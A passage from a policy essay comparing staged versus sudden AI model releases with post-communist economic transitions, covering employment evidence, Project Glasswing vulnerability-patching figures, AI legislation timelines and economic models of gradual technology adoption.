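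The evidence on drinking also only partly supports the case against fast privatisation. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) covers the drinking of homemade spirits, unregistered alcohol and substitutes such as aftershave in 30 towns. Men were much more likely to drink these in fast-privatised towns than in slow-privatised ones if the towns had several large employers. But in the one-company towns, where the earlier study had found the gap in deaths, homemade alcohol was if anything more common where privatisation was slow. If fast privatisation did raise deaths in those towns, homemade alcohol was probably not the reason.

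Fast privatisation probably killed some men who would have survived a slower one, but it cannot explain most of the crisis. If every Russian town had privatised slowly, and the 13% figure held everywhere, deaths would still have risen by more than half as much as they did. The end of the anti-alcohol campaign probably explains much of the rest. Each cause could also have made the other worse, since cheap vodka does more harm to men who have lost their work and routine.

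Dislocation in Russia mostly took forms other than open unemployment. Many firms kept workers on their books but paid them months late or in goods, while the housing and clinics the firms had run decayed. This may be why Earle and Gehlbach found so little evidence for the unemployment channel. Anyone watching only the unemployment rate would have underestimated the damage, and the same could happen with AI if firms cut hours, pay or hiring before they cut jobs.

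### China postponed its layoffs

China had no comparable rise in deaths, and it had few mass layoffs in its first 15 years of reform. In 1997 the Communist Party decided to keep the largest state firms and give up most of the small ones, and over the following years state firms laid off more than 25 million workers.

Giles, Park and Cai (2006), in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, surveyed five large cities and found that unemployment reached double figures in all of them between 1996 and 2001. Older workers and women suffered most, and most help came from relatives rather than the government. Government re-employment centres offered training and paid a small allowance for up to three years, but they reached only some laid-off workers.

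China's gradual reforms postponed much of the dislocation, but they also increased the number of people exposed to it. State employers, including schools and government offices, had about 75 million workers in 1978, about 113 million in 1995 and about 72 million in 2002. Many of those who lost their jobs had started work after the reforms began, in firms that the government later closed or sold.

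The delay was still valuable. State firms produced more than three quarters of China's industrial output in 1978 but about a third by the mid-1990s, so a worker who lost a state job in 1998 had many more private employers to choose from than one who lost it in 1980. The economy was also growing by 7% to 8% a year. In the model's terms, China did little to move its state workers early, but it gave them better jobs to move to. It could have had the same benefit with less hardship if it had limited hiring by state firms. A long, secret hold on an AI model would do similar harm, because students would keep training for work that the model can do.

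### East Germany moved at once, with help

East Germany changed faster than Poland or Russia. On 1 July 1990 it adopted the West German mark and converted wages at one to one. Its firms immediately had to compete with some of the most productive companies in the world. Unions and employers then agreed on rapid pay rises. Industrial output fell by more than half within about a year. Employment dropped from almost 10 million in 1989 to between 6 and 7 million by 1993, a loss of about a third.

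In East Germany, the state could identify the people who lost out in the transition and compensate them. West Germany extended its pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits to the whole East, and put very large numbers of people into early retirement, subsidised short hours or training. Net transfers were roughly 4% to 5% of West German output a year through the 1990s. East German mortality rose briefly around 1990 and then fell quickly, and life expectancy began to catch up with the West's.

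East Germany is the best evidence that a society can survive a very sudden shock to employment if it has enough money and working institutions. Its shock to jobs was larger than Russia's, which is evidence against speed alone having caused Russia's deaths. But East Germany, unlike Russia, had no anti-alcohol campaign whose end could have raised mortality, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the transfers from that of alcohol.

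Money did not restore the jobs, and unemployment in the East stayed well above the western rate for more than 20 years. Many young people moved west. Births fell by more than half between 1989 and 1993, a sign of how uncertain people felt even with their incomes protected. Few countries could copy the policy, because it relied on a rich country of more than 60 million people supporting about 16 million East Germans. A country facing a sudden AI release would have to pay for similar help out of what AI adds to its output, and it would need a way to collect that money if most of it went to a few companies abroad.

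### What AI has done to jobs so far

By early 2026, researchers had found that AI had small effects on total employment and larger ones on young workers in a few occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After accounting for firm-wide shocks, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the falls were concentrated where people used AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

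AI may not explain all of that fall, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose. But Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar pattern in the records of 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI reduced their junior staff relative to firms that did not, mainly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing employees.

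When a workforce adjusts through turnover, established workers stay, older ones retire, and fewer beginners take their places. This is gentler than the mass layoffs in China or East Germany, but much of the harm falls on people who chose a course of study three or four years earlier, when they could not have foreseen the change.

Denmark provides the best evidence of small effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots had changed pay and hours by no more than 1% on average. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Danish firms may have been slower than American ones to reorganise around AI, and an average across all ages can hide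 a fall in pay or hours among the youngest workers.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that firms were still using much less AI than they could. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that language models could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while people used Claude at work for 33%. It found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but some sign that fewer young people were getting jobs in them.

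All these data predate the public release of Fable 5 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so they cannot show what the strongest models have done to jobs. They do roughly suggest that when AI reached most workers depended much more on how slowly firms adopted it than on when developers released models. According to the US Census Bureau, fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10% did two years later, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. A 15-week hold like that on Mythos Preview would have made that wait about a tenth longer.

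Software is already different because a programmer who uses a coding agent every day can switch to a stronger model the day it comes out, without a new contract or retraining. The same will be true of other occupations once their firms have connected AI to their records and routines. Release dates matter little to a firm until it has finished this work, and a great deal afterward.

Withholding a model for years is more dangerous for workers than the evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests. While a developer holds back its best model for three years, firms can keep installing weaker ones. If the developer then releases the strong model to everyone at once, many employers will be able to switch to it within days, and the slow adoption that protected most workers after ChatGPT will protect far fewer.

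## How institutions adapt before and after a release

Withholding a model helps society only if somebody uses the time to prepare. A company that runs a web server can repair a flaw before the public gets the model that found it. But a court can't rule on a harm nobody has suffered yet, and a school can't easily redesign its exams around a model its teachers have never tried. People who favour withholding tend to have institutions like the company in mind, while people who favour early release tend to think of ones like the court and the school.

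Transition economists similarly disagreed about whether to build institutions before markets or let markets create the need for them. China kept its planning institutions working for years while markets grew beside them. Russia freed its markets before it had courts or tax offices that could cope with them.

### How dual-track pricing worked

Suppose a steelworks under dual-track pricing must deliver its planned 100 tonnes a year to a tractor factory at 500 yuan a tonne and may sell any extra steel at market prices. The first extra tonne would cost a little over 500 yuan to make, and other firms would pay up to 700 for it. Each further tonne costs more to make and attracts a lower offer, until at a total of 120 tonnes the cost and the offer are both 600 yuan. The steelworks therefore sells 20 extra tonnes at 600 yuan each.

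If the government had freed the price of all the steel instead, the steelworks would also have made 120 tonnes and charged 600 yuan a tonne, but the tractor factory would have paid 100 yuan more for each of its 100 tonnes. The table shows each side's gain or loss in yuan compared with the plan.

| Reform | Tractor factory | Steelworks | New buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole price freed at once | −10,000 | +11,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 |
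| Dual track | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 |

Both reforms create the same new value, because in both cases the steelworks compares the cost of an extra tonne with the market price. The dual track does so without taking 10,000 yuan from the tractor factory. This is why Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, call it "Pareto-improving", which means that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

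The example assumes that the planners sent the steel to the firms that valued it most, but they often didn't. Qian (2002) explains in *How Reform Worked in China* that resale can correct this. If the tractor factory has little use for its steel, it can buy at 500, sell at 600 and keep the difference, so the steel reaches a firm that values it more and the factory still loses nothing. Bramall objects in *Chinese Transition Paths* that resale also enriched people who could get hold of cheap state goods.

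The Chinese economy gradually outgrew the plan. Between 1978 and 1988, state grain purchases from farmers rose only from 47.8 to 50.5 million tonnes, while total grain production rose from 305 to 394 million. Planned coal deliveries grew from 329 million tonnes in 1981 to 427 million in 1989, but coal outside the plan more than doubled, from 293 to 628 million, mainly because of small rural mines. The plan's share of steel fell from 52% to 30% between 1981 and 1990.

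China's second track also produced real market prices from the start, so managers and planners could learn what goods were worth while most deliveries still followed the plan. Hungarian officials had tried after 1968 to set prices as they thought a market would. Qian considers this a failure because firms bargained with the officials for prices that would keep the firms afloat.

China opened the market early, rather than withholding it while it prepared, and protected the old arrangements from it. A similar policy for AI would release a capability and keep some existing obligations in force. For example, a legal aid office could keep its lawyers and their present caseload while an AI system handled clients the office used to turn away. The lawyers would lose nothing, and the office would learn how well the system worked. But the office's funder might still cut the lawyers unless somebody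 had the power to prevent it.

### The conditions it needed

The steelworks is always tempted to cheat, because every quota tonne it secretly sells on the market brings in 100 yuan more than the plan pays, or 10,000 yuan for the whole quota. Lau and colleagues therefore conclude that the scheme works only if the plan was feasible to begin with and the state keeps enforcing it. Qian points out that the Chinese government needed its power to carry out a reform that hurt nobody, whereas reform is usually thought to need a strong state to impose unpopular changes.

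Planners also have to keep the quota fixed. If they see the steelworks making 120 tonnes and raise next year's quota to match, its managers will learn to hide what they can produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Roland thought they still did not fully understand how a government could prevent it.

Che and Facchini (2004), in *Dual Track Liberalization*, find that an unexpected reform leaves nobody worse off, but an anticipated one leads people to shift trade from one period to another, which may leave some people worse off. For example, a steelworks that expects to sell freely next year might hold back steel this year and leave its customers short.

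The most important of these conditions is that the government can make firms meet the plan, and by 1991 the Soviet government no longer could. Roland suggests that a dual track might itself have helped keep the Russian state from collapsing, but leaves open whether anyone could have enforced it.

### Local pilots and special zones

China also tested many reforms in a few places before extending them. Lin, Cai and Li write in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy* that the government had no well-designed blueprint and proceeded piecemeal, often by experiment. Some villages in Anhui province divided their collective land among households in 1978, before national policy allowed it, and the leadership later extended the practice nationwide.

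In 1980 the Chinese government opened four special economic zones on the southern coast, where foreign firms paid lower taxes and employers could hire workers on contracts. The best known is Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. In the zones, officials could write rules for a market before the rest of the country had one. In December 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of state land, although the constitution prohibited such deals. The national legislature amended the constitution four months later.

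A failure in Shenzhen would have done China little harm, but a success there showed only that a reform worked beside Hong Kong and with Beijing's support. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 policy trials from four decades and found that this problem was common. In over 80% of the trials, the chosen places were more economically developed than others. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and they could not do the same when a policy went nationwide. The central government did not fully allow for either bias when it judged the results.

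China's pilots were therefore more useful for exposing bad reforms than for predicting how well good ones would work elsewhere. A reform that fails in a rich city with an ambitious mayor will probably fail in a poor city too. The zones also should not be credited with most of China's growth. Qian notes that foreign investment was tiny throughout the 1980s and that inland provinces also grew fast, though not as fast as the coast.

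### Russia's laws and Russia's courts

Russia passed a competition law in March 1991, nine months before it freed prices, while Poland passed one almost eight weeks after freeing them. Roland adds that Russia adopted many important company, commercial and financial laws, often with help from prominent scholars. But the state enforced the laws badly, and Russians had less confidence in their courts than Central Europeans had in theirs. Large firms resisted paying tax, and racketeers preyed on new businesses. Some basic laws also came late. The first part of a new civil code took effect in 1995, and the first part of a tax code in 1999.

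China also had little rule of law, so weak courts cannot fully explain why its transition differed. Qian argues that China had workable substitutes. The state attacked private business in several political campaigns during the 1980s, so owning a factory privately was risky. Factories owned by township or village governments were safer, because national leaders relied on those governments to keep order, build roads and maintain irrigation. The governments could also use the factories' profits for this work. In 1992 such enterprises reinvested 59% of their after-tax profits and spent 40% on local public needs. In 1993 firms owned by local governments of all kinds produced 42% of China's industrial output.

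This was a poor way to protect property by the standards of a rich market economy, but it worked when the market needed it, unlike many of Russia's better-designed laws.

### Disorganisation

Planners had also told each factory whom to supply, and once they stopped, someone else had to match suppliers with customers. *Disorganization*, by Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer (1997), explains how output can collapse in the meantime, even if every firm acts sensibly.

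Suppose ten suppliers each make one part of a tractor worth 100,000 roubles, and no other firm makes those parts. One supplier gets an outside offer of 12,000 roubles for its work. If it accepts, the factory can't build the tractor, and the other nine suppliers have parts that nobody else wants. Output then falls from 100,000 roubles to 12,000. The factory would pay that supplier 13,000 roubles to stay, but it can't tell which suppliers have other offers. If all ten claim to have one, the factory would have to pay 130,000 roubles, more than the tractor is worth.

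Long supply chains are the most fragile. If each supplier has an independent 95% chance of staying, a factory that needs one supplier can produce 95% of the time, a factory that needs ten can produce 60% of the time, and a factory that needs 20 can produce 36% of the time. Firms in established market economies protect themselves with enforceable contracts, alternative suppliers and the value of a good reputation, but most post-communist firms had little of any of these in 1992.

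Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell furthest for the goods that were most complex to produce, and that disorganisation mattered more in the former Soviet Union than in Central Europe. This fits their theory but is not conclusive, because complex goods such as machinery and weapons also lost many buyers when governments cut investment and military spending.

Roland mentions another possible cause of the slump that also involves supply chains. Many Soviet products had only one maker, so when the government freed prices, each monopolist raised the price it charged the next firm in the chain, and output shrank at every stage.

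The dual track prevents disorganisation because a supplier must deliver its quota before it can accept an outside offer. Roland thinks the Soviet bloc could have used the same method for its foreign trade, by keeping the old deliveries going and freeing only additional trade. This made economic sense, but Central European governments wanted to leave the bloc as fast as possible. In early 1990 the Polish and Czechoslovak governments insisted on being free to export where they liked, and the Soviet Union replied that from 1991 its customers would have to pay world prices in hard currency.

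### Whether institutions form only under pressure

Advocates of the big bang had a serious argument against waiting for good institutions before creating private firms. A country in which the state owns everything has no use for a bankruptcy court, so nobody pushes for a good one, and its judges have no cases to learn from. Reformers who wait for such institutions may wait forever. Andrei Shleifer, an economist who advised the Russian government on privatisation, was among those who expected new owners to demand secure property rights once they had property to protect.

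Poland supports this argument fairly well. It created its competition office within months of freeing prices, opened a stock exchange in 1991 and introduced a modern income tax in 1992. But it already had a commercial code from 1934 to build on, and because Poland hoped to join the European Union, lawmakers knew what kind of rules to write.

In Russia, many new owners used their influence to block stronger law enforcement. Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz (2004) argued in *After the Big Bang?* that an owner who intends to invest in a factory wants good courts, while one who intends to sell the machines and send the money abroad is better off without them. Each owner's choice depends partly on what they expect the others to do. If most owners doubt that the rule of law will come, selling the machines is safer, and too few people are left to demand better courts.

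Pressure therefore led to institutions when the people under pressure stood to gain from them. Releasing an AI capability does not by itself ensure that such people will demand rules. A hospital that has to answer for a model's mistakes will probably want clear standards, but a firm that profits while the rules are vague may not.

### What partners did with early access to Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing directly tested whether institutions can prepare during a hold. It began with a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that within a month most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and more than 10,000 altogether. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla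 found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

The update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects. The May figures below come from the update and from a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which quoted the company's public count. The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

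| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patches by 23. The backlog roughly tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

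The delay comes mostly from checking and patching flaws rather than finding them. Outside security firms reproduce some of the flaws and judge their severity before Anthropic reports them, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check. By October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, and in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) it blamed a shortage of people to check them. The maintainers are overloaded too, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. According to the May update, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average covers only flaws already fixed, which may be the easier ones.

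Critics doubt that the project achieved much. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details after a disclosure period. Outsiders can then check that the company has not altered its findings, but they can't judge how serious the flaws are until the details are released.

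VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 possible flaws, or about 0.6%. This figure makes the project look worse than it was. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard shows 629 patches. Maintainers also can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so it is fairer to compare the patches with the 5,087 reported flaws. That gives 12%, which is still low after seven months.

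A stronger criticism concerns the quality of the reports. Anthropic says that reviewers confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also excludes reports that go to maintainers without a review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. One project is a small sample, but every false report takes time from people who already have too little.

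VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. The figures alone don't show whether the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic implied or whether maintainers fixed them before attackers could use them.

The hold was short by industry standards. Researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but only 63 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5. If a partner reported a flaw on the first day, its maker would still have had almost four weeks of the usual 90 days left when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's decision to keep the hacking functions restricted after the launch probably helped slower organisations more than the hold did.

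More time would help some organisations much more than others. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in the open-source projects. The businesses were repairing their own code with paid staff, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Like China's pilot cities, the Glasswing partners were mostly better equipped than everyone else, so their success is weak evidence of how a small hospital or a town council would cope.

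### Adaptation buffers

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period of preparation an "adaptation buffer". It is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. Toner notes that the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls quickly once one laboratory has reached it, so governments can't keep a dangerous capability rare for long without very intrusive controls. But they do get some warning, and Toner argues that society should use this time to build defences, such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

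An adaptation buffer exists whether or not a developer withholds its model. The buffer ends when others catch up, so one company cannot extend it much by withholding its model, but secrecy can waste part of it. The buffer for general ability lasted 36 weeks, counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to the day anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most outsiders could not use the first six weeks to adapt because they didn't know about Mythos Preview. The buffer for hacking ability may be longer.

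*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, argues that telling a few partners is not enough, because restricted access misses most of the benefits of a public release. According to the post, wide use reveals what a model can do and makes society aware of it. If the gap between internal and public models grows, AI may advance faster than people outside the laboratories can understand it or respond. The post recommends delaying a public release only if the developer also slows its research and its own use of the model.

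It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also considers a strategy of always keeping the public some way behind, so that defenders have better tools. It objects that this strategy requires discipline, costs a great deal of money and leaves society badly prepared if the gap closes suddenly.

Events in 2026 support only part of this argument. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but its existence was public, and according to Anthropic the announcement alone prompted many organisations outside the project to check their code with public models. The White House issued its executive order on testing such models eight weeks after the announcement, when the public still could not use Mythos Preview. Some institutions can evidently act on a credible description of a model. A security team, for example, already knows how to respond to better attackers and only needs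 to know that they are coming. Schools and courts have more to learn from use, so a description is unlikely to be enough for them.

### Holds are much shorter than lawmaking

Legislatures work far more slowly than security teams. The table shows the time from the formal proposal of three laws to the start of their main duties for developers of advanced AI.

| Law | Proposed | Duties begin | Time |
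|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

Even the California law took more than three times as long as the 15-week hold on Mythos Preview, and it built on an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Legislators would barely have had time to schedule a hearing during the holds on GPT-5.6, which lasted 13 days, and GPT-6 Astra, which lasted 27.

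A government can move faster by executive order, but the order may settle little. When the agencies' 60 days under the 2026 order ran out, companies still didn't know how long a review would take. Russia's competition law had a similar weakness, since it was enacted before anyone could make it work.

A hold of several years would give legislators enough time, but they might not know what rules to write. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators had begun to discuss such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they wrote the rules for the most capable ones afterwards. During the seven months when OpenAI had GPT-4 and the public did not, European legislators could learn almost nothing from it. But the duties for general-purpose models began only 32 months after ChatGPT's release,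 by which time OpenAI had released several stronger models.

These laws also regulate public models more than internal ones. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the EU's requirements apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, and California requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a new frontier model. New York's law has similar requirements. The post warns that such rules could encourage companies to keep models internal for longer. The effect may be small, because a developer can prepare most of the paperwork while still training the model, and California also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But requirements that take effect at release do little to help institutions prepare during a hold.

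Testing agencies were the best prepared. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examined GPT-5.6 during its 13-day preview, began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Britain founded its own institute the same month. Both governments were reacting to models that the public could already use, and by 2026 they had staff who could test a much stronger model within days.

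## Whether a release can be undone

Releasing a model in steps delays its benefits. The delay is worthwhile if the developer learns something from the first step and can still reverse it easily when the results are bad. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models this choice for the reforms in Eastern Europe.

*On the speed of economic reform* (Merlevede and Schoors, 2005) models a government with two reforms that work well only together, which it can introduce at once or one after the other. A government sure of success should introduce both at once, because one reform alone works badly and there is no reason to wait. A government that can undo both at no cost should do the same, because it risks nothing by experimenting. Introducing them one at a time is better when the outcome is uncertain and undoing both is expensive.

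### What a first step is worth

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that releasing a withheld model has a 70% chance of turning out well, which would be worth 100 to society. If it turns out badly, the developer has to withdraw it, at a cost of 80 after a full release or 15 after a limited first step. Going on to a second step costs 10 in delay. The expected values are

at once: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 80 = 46

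in steps: 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 15 = 58.5.

Steps are better by 12.5, but only because the first step always exposes a bad outcome. If it reveals nothing, the developer goes ahead anyway, and a bad outcome then costs 80 for the withdrawal and 10 for the delay:

in steps, learning nothing: 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 90 = 36.

That is 10 worse than releasing the model at once. The table shows the value each number would need, with the others unchanged, for the two policies to be equally good.

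| Quantity | In the example | A sudden release is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 70% | Above 87% |
| Cost of withdrawal after full release | 80 | Below 38 |
| Cost of withdrawal after step one | 15 | Above 57 |
| Cost of delay | 10 | Above 28 |
| Share of bad outcomes that step one exposes | 100% | Below 44% |
| Chance of stopping a good release by mistake after step one | 0% | Above 17% |

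A release in steps can also be worthwhile when a sudden one would be too risky. If the chance of a good outcome were only 30%, a sudden release would be worth −26, which is worse than withholding the model, but a release in steps would still be worth 16.5. Dewatripont and Roland similarly found that gradual reforms can be easier to start.

### What a small release can miss

A limited release is a poor test for harms that very few users cause. If one user in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a user. A release to 100 million would include about 1,000.

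Who takes part also matters. The partners in Project Glasswing were defending their own software, so their good behaviour was no evidence of what criminals would do with Mythos Preview. The contest in which outsiders tried to break Fable 5's safeguards was a better test of that.

Some harms appear only when many people use a model at once. An applicant who uses AI to write job applications may get more interviews, but if every applicant does it, employers stop trusting applications. Other harms take years to appear. A school that tries a model for one term can count cases of cheating, but it can't tell whether its pupils will still learn to write.

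Releasing weaker models before stronger ones has another weakness, because the next model may be able to do something the last one couldn't. GPT-6 Astra can complete a browser attack, for example, and OpenAI could not have seen how people would misuse that ability by watching the users of GPT-5.6 Sol, which lacked it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, express the problem in a formula. If *κ* is the smallest number of users that guarantees an answer, a test on *n* users produces one with probability

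*π* = (*n*/*κ*)^*α*,

where *α* is between 0 and 1 and is low when small tests work well. Suppose *κ* is a million and a developer tests a model on 10,000 people. With *α* at 0.1, the test has a 63% chance of producing an answer, and with *α* at 0.5 it has a 10% chance. In the example above, a first step had to expose 44% of bad outcomes to be worth the delay, so this test would be worthwhile in the first case and a waste of time in the second. Nobody has measured *α* for any harm from AI, and it surely differs between them.

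Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator either allow a release immediately or require a test with a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the AI model. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else, and a regulator can't see how optimistic each developer is. They describe Project Glasswing as precisely the kind of test their model predicts, but it only partly fits, because its main aim was repairs, which are useful even if the developer learns nothing.

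### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a technology like AI gradually, and that the best path is "typically convex", meaning slow at first and then faster. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's abilities. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

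Let *N* be a sector's yearly output with the new technology, *O* its output with the old one, and *D* the yearly damage it would do after a disaster. In the simplest case, the sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*)/(*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, *μ* is the chance that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the permanent loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is its old output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate *ρ* minus the growth rate of the old technology (*g*) or the new one (*G*) turns these yearly losses into present values.

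In a working paper that preceded the article, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assigned values to these quantities. They assumed a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster, a 50% chance of being trapped, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assumed that the old technology grows by 2% a year. If no disaster happens, their formula gives the following path.

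| Years | Remaining chance that the technology is disastrous | Sectors using it, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Society should take longer to complete the switch to the better technology, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay hardly matters.

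The exact dates deserve little weight, because they depend on the assumption that trapped sectors do more harm than good forever, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution. But the general path is directly relevant to long holds. In this example, it is best to use the new technology nowhere for 9 or 18 years, depending on its growth rate, and then to introduce it sector by sector, starting where it could do the least damage. The model can therefore justify a long hold, but only if the release that follows is gradual.

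In the model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous sectors going first. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads false information. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 but kept restrictions on hacking and biology.

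All this depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that a harm appears only if people use the technology and that more use makes it more likely to appear.

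For example, suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 3 in each if it turns out to be harmful, and that society values the second period at 90% of the first. With a 40% chance of harm, full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. Society can then stop if it is and continue if it isn't, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The total is a gain of 0.34, so society should adopt AI at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

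Society should adopt AI more carefully if it can't reverse the adoption. With a 30% chance of harm, AI is worth using on average, but the best plan is to start at about 59% of full use. That plan is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full use from the start.

Gans compares how fast society should adopt AI in the first period with how fast it should adopt it if it could learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

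| How people learn of harms | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

So the two sides disagree about facts that could in principle be checked. Waiting is better if tests reveal the harm and adoption is hard to reverse, and early use is better if only use reveals the harm and people can easily stop. Gans's result also holds only if the damage during the trial is bearable. If the first sign of trouble is an engineered epidemic, people would learn of the danger too late.

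The AI record suggests that whether a harm can be found before release depends on the kind of harm. Tests revealed Astra's hacking ability, and staff use revealed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, both before any public release. Effects on schools, hiring and public debate depend on how millions of people respond to one another. Gans argues that a laboratory can find a technology's direct effects but not these wider ones, and gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial.

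Even so, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for general readers, Gans proposes more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing or releasing everything and waiting for complaints.

### Russia made privatisation hard to reverse

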